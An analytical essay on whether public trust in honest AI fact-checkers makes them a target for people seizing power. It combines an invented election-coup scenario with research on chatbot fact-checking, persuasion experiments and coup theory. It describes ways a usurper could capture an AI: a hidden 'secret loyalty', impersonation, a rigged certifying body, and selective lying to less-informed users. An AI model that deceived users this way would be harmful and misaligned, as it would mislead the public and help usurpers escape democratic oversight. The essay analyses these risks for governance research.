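# Public trust in honest AI as a target for people seeking to seize power

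## What is the worry, and what does it assume?

People now use AI chatbots to check facts, including political ones. If a chatbot answers honestly and people know it, they may turn to it in a political crisis, when they trust little else. That gives anyone trying to seize power a reason to take over or imitate the chatbot and use its reputation to make the seizure look lawful. The same trust could also help stop the seizure, because an honest chatbot would tell millions of people that the seizure was unlawful. Researchers in AI governance have written about parts of this problem since 2021, mostly in work on AI lying and AI-assisted coups.

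### A disputed election, told twice

An invented case shows how both things could happen. A president loses an election. The electoral commission publishes the count, and he says that his opponents rigged it. Two days later he signs an emergency decree that postpones the handover of power and orders the army to take charge of the ballot papers, and he says the decree is lawful. Millions of people, including army officers, court clerks, newspaper editors and a provincial police chief, ask the AI they use every day whether anyone rigged the count and whether the decree is lawful.

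Suppose first that the AI is honest. It answers that observers from both parties signed the tallies, that the courts heard the fraud complaints and rejected them, and that the constitution gives the president no power to postpone a handover. Where the law is unclear, it says so. The president's supporters and opponents get the same answer. The police chief, who had half believed the decree, now has a reason to do nothing until the supreme court rules.

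Now suppose an ally of the president gains control of the AI's answers a week before the vote. The AI still writes in the same tone, adds caveats and cites sources. It answers that investigators have found serious irregularities in three districts, that the courts have not finished their work, and that the decree falls within the president's emergency powers until they do. None of this is true. The police chief would have dismissed the same claims from the president's spokesman. But this AI has been right about his tax return, his daughter's asthma and the last two elections, so he believes it and enforces the decree.

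### Honesty, truthfulness and trust

The president in this story is a usurper, meaning a person or group trying to take or keep power outside the rules for granting it. Usurpers can be sitting leaders as well as colonels. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies how societies could handle very capable AI, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects first among the people who might use AI to stage a coup. The AI in the story is an arbiter of fact, a source that people on different sides of a dispute trust to settle what happened. The ally captures it, which means he gains control of what it says, or appears to say, while people go on trusting it.

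"Honest" needs more care. In everyday speech an honest source and an accurate source are much the same thing, but Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, pulled them apart with three definitions:

- A system is honest if, for every statement S, whenever it states S it believes S.
- It is truthful if, whenever it states S, S is true.
- It is undeluded if, whenever it believes S, S is true.

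A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, since it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. They use an AI's "beliefs" to mean, roughly, whatever best predicts its behaviour where it acts competently and also corresponds to the computations behind that behaviour. No system gets everything right, so in practice they call an AI truthful if it seldom states falsehoods, but they treat honesty as something a system could achieve completely.

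A speaker can be honest without being truthful if they sincerely believe something false. Evans and colleagues give the example of a company spokesperson who sincerely repeats a falsehood that other people in the company know to be false. In the disputed election, the president's ally might doctor the commission's database rather than tamper with the AI. The AI would then honestly report false figures because it believed them. A developer could also deliberately give a system a false belief for only as long as it was useful, and the system would pass any test that compared its statements with its beliefs. Evans and colleagues call this "strategic delusion", and it is one of their reasons for preferring truthfulness as the standard to enforce.

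Their definition of honesty also allows an AI to mislead by omission. An AI could tell the police chief, correctly, that lawyers have filed forty complaints about the count, and not mention that the courts dismissed all forty. It would have asserted only what it believed. Most people would still call that dishonest, and they would be right to when the AI is an arbiter of fact in a crisis. In the sense that matters here, an honest AI asserts only what it believes and does not try to create false beliefs by other means.

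Trust is people's reliance on a source, and trustworthiness is whether the source deserves it. *Caveat usor* (2023), a paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, discusses "trust sceptics", philosophers who think it is a category mistake to speak of trusting a machine and that people merely rely on it, as they do on other devices. The paper proposes that people can trust machines in one sense, by taking an unquestioning attitude in which they stop asking whether the machine is doing its job. The dispute matters little to a usurper, who only needs the police chief not to check. The chief trusts the AI as much after the ally takes control as he did before, even though it is no longer trustworthy.

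### Where the idea comes from

Evans and colleagues wrote when the best-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-3. They noted that it made so many mistakes that most people knew not to trust it. This was partly why its falsehoods did little harm. They expected later systems to make fewer accidental errors and so win more trust, while also getting better at picking falsehoods that people would believe. They proposed a standard against "negligent falsehoods", statements that an AI of its time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. Some bodies would certify AI systems against the standard and others would rule on disputed statements.

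They also discussed how their own proposal could go wrong, and brought up Orwell's Ministry of Truth. Politicians might appoint sympathetic judges, human or AI, to the body that rules on what is true. Later rulings would rely on earlier ones, and on AI systems the body had already passed as truthful, so an initial bias could persist for a long time.

Forethought's April 2025 report on coups covered people who use AI to seize power, and models that appear to respect the law while secretly serving a small group. In December, Forethought published the much more hopeful *Design Sketches* (2025), which described AI tools that would show readers what to trust but left the risks of those tools for a later article.

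Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* (2026) comes closest to the worry in the election story. It warns that a tool widely trusted to adjudicate what is true "has enormous influence", and that if the trust is misplaced, the tool could be very hard to dislodge. It uses the term "trust lock-in" for cases where such a tool keeps its users' trust without deserving it. Forethought has in mind either someone with an agenda who offers a supposedly neutral tool, or a mediocre tool that arrived early and then recommends itself over its rivals. The AI in the election story instead earned its trust honestly and was corrupted later, which arguably makes the problem worse, because anyone who looks up its record will find a good one.

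*The importance of AI character* (MacAskill and Davidson, 2026) includes a constitutional crisis among its scenarios. A head of state issues an order that may or may not be legal, the branches of government disagree, and AI systems are already at work in military logistics, law enforcement and communications. If nobody has tested the systems against such a case, nobody knows what they will do, and that uncertainty is itself destabilising. The outcome depends on what the AI systems do when the order arrives. In the election story, the AI gives no orders and moves no troops, so the outcome depends on what people believe after reading its answer.

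Forethought kept publishing on related questions through the autumn of 2026, including Tom Davidson's *Hard cases for AI behavioural design* in October and Stefan Torges's *Paths to extreme power concentration* in November. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who was joint first author on *Truthful AI*, now writes for Forethought.

### The argument in four premises

Put together, the pieces make an argument of this kind:

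1. Many people rely on the AI to settle contested facts.
2. A usurper gains from what those people believe about the facts.
3. A usurper can capture the AI's voice before its users withdraw their trust.
4. The harm then exceeds what the usurper could have done without a trusted AI.

Therefore, whoever builds public trust in an honest AI also builds a target.

The worry assumes that people rely on the AI to judge what is true. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026), by researchers at Google, describes a trend in which people hand AI systems the work of producing, validating and curating knowledge. Validation is the part that matters here, since a great many people could use an AI for recipes and homework without treating it as an arbiter of fact. For the election story to work, the president's supporters and opponents both have to accept the AI's answers, which isn't guaranteed.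 MacAskill and Davidson point out that an AI that appears to carry the values of one company or ideology risks a political backlash, and an AI that half the country dismisses as partisan is much less useful to someone seeking power.

The president cares what a police chief thinks about the count because he needs the police chief's cooperation. Forethought observes that even dictators today rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, any of whom can refuse. MacAskill and Davidson recall the Soviet coup of 1991, which collapsed after the commanders of the Alpha Group special forces refused the plotters' order to storm the Russian White House. But the main theme of Forethought's coup report is that sufficiently advanced AI could replace the soldiers and officials whose consent a usurper now needs. A president with a robot army would have less use for an AI that people trust. So the worry about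 trust applies most clearly while people still hold those posts, and it doesn't require AI nearly as capable as the systems in that report.

Most of the dispute is about whether a usurper can exploit public trust in an AI while people still trust it. There are three ways to do this. The first is to alter the model, for instance by giving it a secret loyalty, which is a hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group. The second is to impersonate the AI by passing off forged words, or another system's words, as its own. The third is to control the standard by which others judge the AI's honesty, so that an official body vouches for false answers or condemns true ones.

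Users may not notice the lies. Evans and colleagues point out that an AI that talks to each person separately can lie to the people who know least about a subject and tell the truth to those who know enough to object. In the election story, the AI would describe the decree accurately to constitutional lawyers and falsely to the police chief. The president needs only days, and it might take that long for anyone to compare the two accounts.

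An AI's record is also weaker protection than it seems. MacAskill and Davidson note that constitutional crises are rare, so market pressure does little to shape how an AI behaves in one. Ten thousand good answers about tax returns are evidence of how the AI handles tax returns and, to some extent, of its general honesty, but they can't rule out a change made last week or a disposition that shows only in a crisis.

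Unlike newspaper readers, people using an AI can ask follow-up questions, such as whether a neutral third party would find the last answer misleading. Evans and colleagues call this "truthfulness amplification". It works when a truthful AI has left something out, but a captured AI will mostly give a second false answer, unless whoever captured it was careless.

The harm from a captured AI should be compared with what the president could do in a world with no trusted AI. He would still have a party, friendly broadcasters and as much machine-written propaganda as he cares to pay for. His firm supporters believe him anyway, and his firm opponents might not believe even the AI. Capturing the AI wins him the people in between, plus the officials whose job requires them to ask whether an order is legal before they carry it out. If there are few such people, or if he could have won them over by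 other means, the trusted AI has added little to the harm.

Even if all four premises are true, it follows only that the trust creates something worth stealing. Whether people should still build that trust depends on how valuable it is while the AI stays honest.

### The argument on the other side

If the first two premises hold but capture fails, the people a usurper needs, such as police chiefs, rely on a source he doesn't control. They can learn from it that the count was sound and the decree has no legal basis. The wide audience and acceptance across sides that made the AI worth capturing now work against him, because more police chiefs get the correct answer.

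Low trust isn't safe either. Evans and colleagues point out that people who can't tell true statements from false ones can avoid being deceived only by disbelieving both. In the election story, a public that believes nothing has no shared way to establish that the president lost. That can benefit him, particularly if he already commands the army.

Forethought's sketches go further, describing tools that would add context to misleading claims anywhere on the internet, track how reliable public figures' past statements turned out to be, and trace claims back to their original evidence. Forethought suggests that together these tools could "at least conceivably" make trustworthiness easy to track and honesty worthwhile for politicians. That caution is fair, because the tools are only designs and haven't been tested in a coup. Forethought also expects unreliable people to attack the tools that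 expose them and perhaps launch rival ones. The president would call the honest AI biased, and some of its users would believe him.

There is also a limit to how much an honest AI can help. Whether someone altered the tallies is a question of fact, but competent lawyers may disagree about whether the decree is lawful, as in MacAskill and Davidson's scenario. An honest AI then has to say that the law is unsettled, which helps the police chief less than a flat no would but still denies the president the flat yes he wants.

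The two arguments share their first half, so more trust in the AI strengthens both. They differ on whether people's trust changes when the AI's trustworthiness does, and how quickly. Forethought raises a similar question about its own tools, asking whether people will have appropriate trust in the good ones and not in distorted or misleading ones. The president would gain little from capturing the AI if users left within hours, but if they took two weeks, the police chief would already have enforced the decree and the army would have the ballot papers.

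## Do people rely on AI to settle facts, and does its word change their beliefs?

The worry starts from the claim that many people use AI to settle disputed facts. Researchers can observe this on X (formerly Twitter), where anyone can tag a chatbot under a post, ask whether the post is true, and get a public reply. Most of the research concerns Grok, X's own chatbot, and Perplexity, a search chatbot from another company.

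Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted the English-language requests of this kind from February to September 2025, but their total has changed between versions of the paper. Indicator, a publication about online deception, reported almost 1.4 million from an early draft, and the version of February 2026 later gave 1,671,841. The fifth version, dated September 2026 and retitled *Fact-checking using AI*, gives 1,555,275, according to Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, a study of more recent requests. That is about 6,400 requests a day, a small number for a network with hundreds of millions of users. In the February version, fact-checks made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots and were mainly about politics, economics and current events.

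Some of these people tag Grok just to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren collected 47,899 queries from January and February 2026 and used a language model to sort them. It classed 24.4% as rhetorical or as containing no question. Renault and colleagues had set aside only about 5% of answers as humorous. The two shares measure different things, but by either one, most of the requests look sincere.

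*Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) gives reasons to treat the totals with caution. It uses a random sample of 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, the first weeks after X built it into the site. People wanted to verify a claim in 17.8% of them. But 76.8% of the users tagged Grok only once in that period, and fewer than 2% did so five times or more. The median reply had 44 views and no likes. Grok's replies are public, but most reach few people besides the person who asked, so a correct answer does little to create common knowledge, where everyone knows a fact and knows that others know it. People were also still trying out a new feature, and their habits may have settled since.

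Grok responds much faster than Community Notes, X's system in which volunteers write corrections and X displays those that raters with differing views find helpful. Grok's median reply took 59 seconds. Only 3.3% of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's final sample ever displayed a note, and the median note appeared 7.3 hours after someone first asked Grok. In the election story, the police chief who wants to know about the decree tonight will get an answer from an AI long before he gets one from volunteers.

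People also ask about claims that turn out to be true. Grok rated 51.4% of the posts in Wack and Warren's sample true, counting only those on which it gave a clear verdict. Professional fact-checkers rate only about 8% of the claims they check as true, because they look for falsehoods. The difference matters when people doubt a sound election result, because a voter who has heard that someone rigged the count needs a source that will confirm it was correct.

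### How often the answers are right

Renault and colleagues hired three professional fact-checkers to rate 188 of the posts. In the latest version of their paper, as Wack and Warren report it, Grok-3's verdict agreed with a fact-checker's 57.9% of the time, about as often as the fact-checkers agreed with one another (59.3%). The gap was wider in the February version, which used 100 posts. There, Grok agreed with a fact-checker 54.5% of the time and Perplexity 57.7%, compared with 64.0% among the fact-checkers.

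Professionals disagree this much because many of the posts people ask about are partly true, or true but misleading, and have no agreed label, so 57.9% doesn't imply an error rate of 42%. This disagreement is useful to a usurper. If two honest experts often give different verdicts on the same post, a false verdict from a captured AI won't stand out as a lie.

The two chatbots also disagree with each other. Renault and colleagues found in February that, on posts both had rated, the two chatbots' verdicts matched 52.6% of the time. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. Wack and Warren found more agreement when they checked a sample of Grok's clear verdicts against a Perplexity model. Among the claims the Perplexity model could resolve, it agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to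 be about posts that don't get a clear verdict of true or false.

Other tests give mixed results, partly because they use different questions. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* tested 15 models on more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had the hard task of picking PolitiFact's exact label out of six, and they did better when given evidence that the researchers had selected. In January 2026, NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) found that 11 leading chatbots repeated false claims in the news more than 28% of the time, though it used only ten claims. In August, NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) put 30 questions to popular chatbots, based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had promoted since December 2025, and the chatbots did well. The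 better result might reflect progress or easier questions.

A seizure of power would be breaking news, which AI fact-checks have handled worst. Cameron Martel, a misinformation researcher at Johns Hopkins University, explains in Glauser (2026), *As Social Media Scales Back Fact-Checking, Can Technologies Fill the Gap?*, that language models have no existing body of text about what is happening now. They can search the web, but in the first hours it may hold little except rumour. Al Jazeera's *As millions adopt Grok to fact-check, misinformation abounds* says that during the Los Angeles protests in June 2025, Grok and ChatGPT wrongly told people that genuine photographs posted by California's governor were old. *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025), by the disinformation research group DFRLab, found similar problems that month when X users asked Grok about footage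 of missile strikes.

Newer evidence comes from the war that began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* tracks how Grok used the work of Factnameh, the organisation's Persian-language fact-checking service. Grok's replies mentioned Factnameh three times on the day before the war, 147 times on the first day and 214 times on the second. By the ceasefire on 8 April, the total was 560 mentions in 17 languages. The most common subject was a missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, which killed 160 children and five staff. Posts on X claimed that footage of the strike came from older attacks in Afghanistan or Pakistan. Factnameh traced key footage to the school, and Grok repeatedly passed that finding on to people who asked.

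ASL19 counted only replies that mentioned its own service, so its figures don't measure how often Grok was right. ASL19 also says that Grok sometimes failed to spot manipulated material. Still, the case shows that an AI can give good answers during a war when human investigators publish quickly and the AI finds their work. If nobody had been checking the footage from Minab, Grok would have had few sources besides the posts that people were asking about.

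Few people check the sources behind a chatbot's answer. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports that in a survey across 27 markets, only 4% of people said they always or often click from a chatbot to the original source. Grok named a source or gave a link in only 30.4% of the replies that Wack and Warren examined, and most of the others referred vaguely to "reports" or searches. An AI under the president's control could therefore give the kind of unsourced answers people are already used to.

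### Trust on ordinary days and in a crisis

People can use a chatbot without trusting it, and surveys measure use and trust separately. Pew, an American polling organisation, has asked about use, and Search Engine Journal's *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High* and Mediaite's *Overhyped?* report its results. The Reuters Institute at Oxford asks about both in its yearly Digital News Report, an online survey that Advanced Television's *Trust in news hits record low* (2026) summarises. The American Press Institute's *Strengths and weaknesses of news sources* measured Americans' confidence in four kinds of source.

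| What the survey asked | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people use AI chatbots, and for what (Search Engine Journal) | US adults; Pew, reported in 2026 | 49% use them; 42% to gather information, 13% for news |
| Where people look first for information about a breaking news event (Mediaite) | 3,560 US adults; Pew, December 2025 | 36% a preferred news organisation, 28% a search engine, 19% social media, 1% an AI chatbot |
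| Whether people trust most news, and whether they trust news from AI chatbots (The Decoder) | Almost 100,000 people in 48 markets took part in the wider 2026 survey | 37% trust most news; 20% trust news from chatbots |
| How much confidence people have in local news, national news, influencers and AI chatbots (American Press Institute) | Americans aged 13 and over | Local news first, chatbots last |

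Americans are less likely to use a chatbot the closer the question is to a crisis. Two in five adults use one to look things up, and about one in five to ask about medicine or diet. One in eight uses one for news, and one in a hundred turns to a chatbot first for breaking news. So a police chief who trusts an AI with his tax return might still turn on the television when he hears about a decree.

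The 1% probably understates how much AI shapes what people read in those first hours. More than a quarter of Pew's respondents go first to a search engine, and 60% of American adults say they read the AI summaries that now appear above search results. Many of those who search will get an AI's account of the event without asking for one. It is hard to say whether they trust it, since they may not think of it as a separate source.

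In the Digital News Report, 44% of people who use chatbots for news trust the news they get from them, compared with 17% of everyone else. Some of that gap must come from people who started using chatbots because they already trusted them, so trust won't necessarily rise to 44% as use spreads. The share of people who get news from a chatbot every week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, while trust in news in general fell to its lowest level since the Reuters Institute began measuring it in 2015.

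A third of the people who use chatbots for news use them to check how reliable a news source is. The Decoder reports that this is especially common where press freedom is weak, as in Hong Kong and Turkey, and where people distrust the news, as in Hungary and Romania. People there have more reason to want an outside opinion and fewer places to get one. A usurper might gain most in such countries, which can't be identified from the averages alone.

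None of these questions compared a chatbot with a government, a court or an electoral commission, the sources it would compete with in a disputed election. Nor has anyone measured trust in AI during an attempted coup. We can therefore only reason by analogy from how people use AI for tax returns to how they would use it to judge emergency decrees. The analogy could fail in either direction, because people might become more careful when the stakes are high, or they might fall back on whatever has worked for them before.

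### What an AI's word does to belief

Experiments show fairly clearly that talking to an AI can change what people believe. In the best-known experiment, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had them argue about it with GPT-4 Turbo for three rounds. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop remained two months later.

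The same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. Costello and a larger group reported in 2026 on experiments with 2,724 Americans in which GPT-4o argued for or against a conspiracy theory that the person was unsure about. With its safeguards removed, the model raised belief about as much as it lowered it. It became much worse at promoting the theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information, but someone trying to seize power wouldn't give that instruction.

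In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was better than champion debaters at changing people's minds. It was also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

These results support the second half of the premise, that AI can change beliefs, but they are weaker evidence that *trust* in AI causes the change. Someone may be persuaded by a well-informed opponent without trusting him. Boissin and colleagues found in 2025 that the debunking dialogues still worked when people thought they were talking to a human, which suggests that the arguments matter more than who makes them. If so, the president in the election story could get much of what he wants from any persuasive model, and capturing the trusted one would add little.

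To measure how a source's name affects belief, researchers have to keep the message the same and change its apparent source. Chae and Tewksbury (2024), in *Perceiving AI intervention does not compromise the persuasive effect of fact-checking*, did roughly this in three experiments with 3,978 people, labelling fact-checks as human work or as AI-assisted. The fact-checks still improved people's ability to tell true from false when the label mentioned AI, but this doesn't show that the label itself helps.

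There are signs that fact-checks and warning labels have more effect on some people when they come from an AI. The LSE USAPP blog (2025) describes an experiment in which fact-checks reduced Republicans' engagement with posts, and AI fact-checks reduced it most. Earlier work by Benjamin Horne found that, among people with little trust in news organisations, a warning label from an AI lowered trust in a headline more than labels from other sources did. Someone trying to seize power could use an AI to reach such people, who are hard to reach through captured newspapers because they don't believe newspapers.

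He, Horne and Nevo (2026) ran the experiment closest to the election story, reported in *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models*. They built two fact-checking chatbots on GPT-5.1 with live web search. One used news from left-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a left-leaning outlook, while the other used right-leaning outlets and was instructed to reflect a right-leaning outlook. In the first study, 412 Americans rated how much they trusted eight political headlines on a five-point scale, asked one chatbot about four of them and the other about the rest, then rated all eight again. In the second study, 293 people each chose one chatbot and used it for all eight headlines.

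On a five-point scale, trust in a true headline rose by 0.93 points in the first study and 1.09 in the second when the chatbot said it was true. Trust in a false headline fell by 0.78 and 0.85 points when the chatbot said it was false. These are large shifts for a conversation that could be as short as one question.

People also followed the chatbots' verdicts when those verdicts were wrong. When a chatbot called a true headline false, trust in the headline fell by 0.96 and 1.02 points, so the error misled people about as much as a correct answer helped them. When it called a false headline true, trust rose by only 0.45 and 0.27 points. If that pattern held in a crisis, a captured AI would be better at making people doubt an accurate vote count than at making them believe in an invented fraud, and doubt might be all that a president who had lost the election needed.

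That last comparison needs some care because He and colleagues didn't assign errors at random. The chatbots made the errors themselves, on 9% to 20% of headlines depending on the chatbot and the kind of headline, and those headlines were probably harder or more ambiguous than the rest. The chatbots also gave reasons and cited sources, so the study can't show how much of the effect came from trust in the chatbot and how much from a reasonable-looking argument. Rating a headline carries no risk, whereas a police chief who enforces an unlawful decree could go to prison and may want more than a chatbot's verdict before he acts.

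The effect also depends on how the AI checks facts. A paper by He and colleagues cites an earlier experiment by DeVerna and others in which ChatGPT's fact-checks didn't generally make people better at judging headlines. ChatGPT had labelled only 15% of the true headlines as true.

### Left and right trust different AIs

The president can win over the people in between only if both sides treat the AI as a fair judge. Partisanship may not prevent this. The American Press Institute found no significant gap between Democrats and Republicans in their confidence in AI chatbots, whereas 22% of Democrats but only 9% of Republicans reported confidence in national news.

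The partisan split appears when people pick a particular chatbot. Renault and colleagues found that people who asked Grok for fact-checks were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, and that the reverse was true of Perplexity. In their experiment with 1,592 Americans, chatbot fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks have in other studies. Democrats and Republicans responded differently when they knew the verdict came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity.

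In the second study by He and colleagues, 88.8% of liberals chose the left-leaning chatbot and 64.2% of conservatives chose the right-leaning one. But once people were using a chatbot, its politics made little difference to how far they followed it. For example, liberals who had to use the right-leaning chatbot mostly changed their ratings in the direction it suggested. The exception was that a chatbot people saw as politically distant did less to raise their trust in true headlines that favoured the other side. So the division comes mainly from which AI people choose to ask, and much less from resistance to what it tells them.

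Warning people that an AI is biased can also make it less persuasive. In a survey experiment with 2,144 Americans in the winter of 2025–26, the strongest of several warnings about political bias cut ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 28%. The president could therefore make even an honest AI less persuasive just by calling it biased.

All this makes any single AI less valuable to capture. Suppose that a tenth of the public is undecided about the election and will believe whatever its usual AI says. Capturing an AI that everyone uses would reach all of those people, but if they are split evenly between two AIs, capturing one reaches only a twentieth of the public, and the other half of the undecided still hear that the count was sound. The president also gains less if he captures the AI his own supporters prefer, because most of its users already believed him. He can't make up the loss just by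 capturing the other side's AI, since its users would be surprised that it agreed with him and might ask why.

Even if trust in AI splits along party lines, control of a trusted AI would still be useful to a president trying to seize power. He needs the support of his own side too, including officials who voted for him but won't break the law, and an AI they trust could tell them that his decree is legal. The split also limits what an honest AI can do, because people who won't ask it can't learn from it that the vote count was sound.

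The market is less evenly divided than it looks from Grok and Perplexity alone. In Pew's survey, 44% of American adults had used ChatGPT, 24% Gemini and only 8% Grok. Most Americans who use AI therefore use a product that neither party has adopted as its own. In the study by He and colleagues, three-quarters of the moderates chose the same one of two chatbots. If a usurper wanted to reach the undecided through a single system, the most popular general-purpose chatbot would be a better target than the one his supporters like best.

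## Why would someone seizing power want a voice known for honesty?

The police chief in the election story wants to know whether the decree is lawful and what everyone else will do about it. He could lose his job or worse if he refuses to enforce it while the other chiefs comply, and he could go to prison if he enforces it while they refuse. The army officers and court clerks who ask the same AI have the same problem, and so do people deciding whether to protest. Game theorists call this a coordination game, because each person does best by doing what the others do.

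### Coups depend on what people expect

Naunihal Singh, in *Seizing Power*, used coordination games to explain why about half of coups fail. He collected data on 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and interviewed coup participants for 300 hours. He argues that soldiers want to end up on the winning side, so they back whoever they think the other soldiers will back. As War on the Rocks explains, he rejects the two usual accounts, in which a coup is a battle or a violent sort of election. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* adds that people on the ground can't easily tell whether a coup is working, and that picking the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

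Plotters therefore try to make success look certain before it is. Singh calls this "making a fact", which Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into thinking that most of the army has already joined. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's coup report, describes the methods in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. The plotters seize a radio station and announce that the senior generals support them and the old government has fallen. They occupy a few important buildings so that the announcement looks true. When nobody contradicts them, listeners take the silence for agreement. Plotters also sometimes call the top commanders to a meeting and tell them that everyone in the room has already agreed, so anyone who objects has to be the first to do so.

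A coup can succeed with only minority support. Davidson imagines a plotter backed by a tenth of the army. The other soldiers may all prefer the old government, but none of them knows that the rest do, and asking around is risky. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumers Handbook*, after the failed coup in Turkey in 2016, that a coup has to appear inevitable. Plotters therefore take over some of the major stations and shut down the others.

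The soldiers in Davidson's example lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Suppose each officer learns privately that the president lost the election. Each might still obey the decree because he thinks the others believe the president. If they all hear the result in the same room, they no longer have that reason to obey. Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first* notes that Singh took much of this from Michael Chwe, who has written about common knowledge in advertising and public ceremonies as well as politics.

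Radio is no longer much use to someone seizing power. The revised edition of Edward Luttwak's handbook *Coup d’État* points out that even very small countries may now have a dozen broadcasters, and that social media is making broadcasting less important. An AI that most officers consult would, by analogy, bring back something like the single national station.

When plotters seize a radio station, the broadcast itself shows that they have enough soldiers to hold the building, so listeners don't need to think the station is honest. A secret takeover of an AI shows people nothing, so the AI's answers change what they expect only if they already trust it. A usurper who wants to use an AI in place of a radio station therefore needs one known for honesty.

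Someone seizing power might also care more about the AI's answers on the army than on the constitution. A police chief deciding whether to enforce a decree probably most wants to know whether the other provinces are enforcing it. If the AI falsely says yes to every chief who asks, they could all start enforcing the decree because they believe the others already are, which would make the answer true by the evening.

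Singh's evidence comes from a period when coups were common. According to Lawfare, 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa and 67% in Latin America had at least one attempt. Davidson says that coups are very rare in robust democracies, where he worries more about a sitting leader who gradually removes the checks on his own power. The president in the election story is also a sitting leader, but his position is close to that of Singh's plotters because he has only days and needs officials to go along with him before they can find out what their colleagues think.

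### Why people follow a public signal too closely

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, worked out how much a shared source of information affects people who care what others do. In their model, each person picks a number and wants it to be close to both an unknown true value and the numbers other people pick. Each person sees two signals about the true value, a public one that is common knowledge and a private one that nobody else sees.

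Let α be the precision of the public signal and β the precision of the private one, where higher precision means smaller errors. Let r, between 0 and 1, be how much people care about matching each other. Each person's best choice is then

choice = (1 − r) × (best guess of the true value) + r × (best guess of the average choice)

When everyone chooses this way, the weight each person puts on the public signal comes out as

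α / (α + β(1 − r))

If people don't care about matching each other, r is 0 and the weight on the public signal is α / (α + β), which is what its accuracy warrants. When the two signals are equally accurate, that weight is one half. It rises to two-thirds if r is 0.5 and to five-sixths if r is 0.8, even though the public signal is no more accurate than before.

This can happen even if nobody is gullible. Suppose a police chief has a friend at the electoral commission who tells him the count was fine, and he trusts this friend as much as he trusts the AI. When he forms his own view of the count, he gives each of them half the weight. But when he guesses what another chief thinks, he knows what the AI told that chief and doesn't know what that chief's own friends said, so he gives his friend's word only a quarter of the weight and the AI's answer the rest. When he guesses what the other chief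 thinks *he* thinks, his friend's word gets an eighth. The more he cares about acting with the others, the more these guesses matter and the closer he comes to doing what the AI's answer suggests.

Morris and Shin conclude that public information helps people coordinate, but that people overreact to it, so any error in it does more damage than it would if they judged it on accuracy alone. Their main example is central banks. They treat the banks' errors as random and assume that people know how accurate the public signal is. The president's ally would instead plant a deliberate error in a source that people wrongly think is as accurate as before, so the model applies to a captured AI only by analogy. The reasoning about other people's beliefs still seems to apply, because it doesn't depend on where the error came from.

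It is less clear that an AI's answers are public in the required sense, because a chatbot talks to one person at a time. For its answer to work like a broadcast, the police chief has to believe that the other chiefs asked too and got the same answer. That is plausible if nearly everyone uses the same AI, but much less so if people use several. A captured AI would also have to give every chief the same answer, because chiefs trying to act together have good reason to phone each other and compare answers.

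### What Montesinos paid for in Peru

Peru in the 1990s provides unusually good evidence of what control of the media is worth to someone subverting a democracy. Vladimiro Montesinos, the head of the secret police, ran the country in the name of President Alberto Fujimori. He bribed judges, politicians and the owners of newspapers and television channels, and he asked for receipts and filmed the meetings. McMillan and Zoido (2004), in *How to Subvert Democracy*, used these records to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000.

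| Whom Montesinos bribed | Approximate total per month | How many he needed |
|---|---|---|
| Television channels | More than $3 million | Every widely watched channel |
| Politicians | Less than $300,000 | Enough for a majority in Congress |
| Judges | $250,000, a rough estimate from incomplete records | Three of five on the Supreme Court, and friendly judges for sensitive cases below it |

The most popular channel alone got $1.5 million a month, about five times the total for all the opposition politicians. Another channel signed a $500,000-a-month contract that let Montesinos review each day's news before it aired and barred the channel from mentioning presidential or congressional candidates without his written approval.

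McMillan and Zoido give two reasons why television cost so much. One is bargaining power. Fujimori's party had 51 of the 120 seats in Congress, so Montesinos needed ten more votes and had 69 opposition members to choose from. If one asked for too much, he could go to another. He couldn't do that with television, because a single popular channel that refused his money could broadcast the scandal to the whole country.

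The other reason is that a television broadcast creates common knowledge. It tells people what the government has done and that everyone else has just found out. This matters because it makes sense for a citizen to resist only if many others will too. Without a broadcast, an honest judge who exposed a corrupt colleague would have struggled to be heard. McMillan and Zoido therefore think that controlling the media was useful to Montesinos on its own, while controlling the courts was no use to him if the media stayed free.

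A simpler explanation is that television owners were rich, so a few thousand dollars a month wouldn't have interested them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this is the full explanation, because the channels were deep in debt.

The prices are better evidence that Montesinos valued a large audience than that he valued a reputation for honesty. The most respected newspaper in the country was probably *El Comercio*, founded in 1839 and still independent. In a recording, Montesinos dismisses it because it printed only 80,000 copies, while the channel he worried about reached two million people. *El Comercio*'s owners might well have turned him down anyway. He also paid the tabloid *El Tío* by the headline, though it was not known for accuracy.

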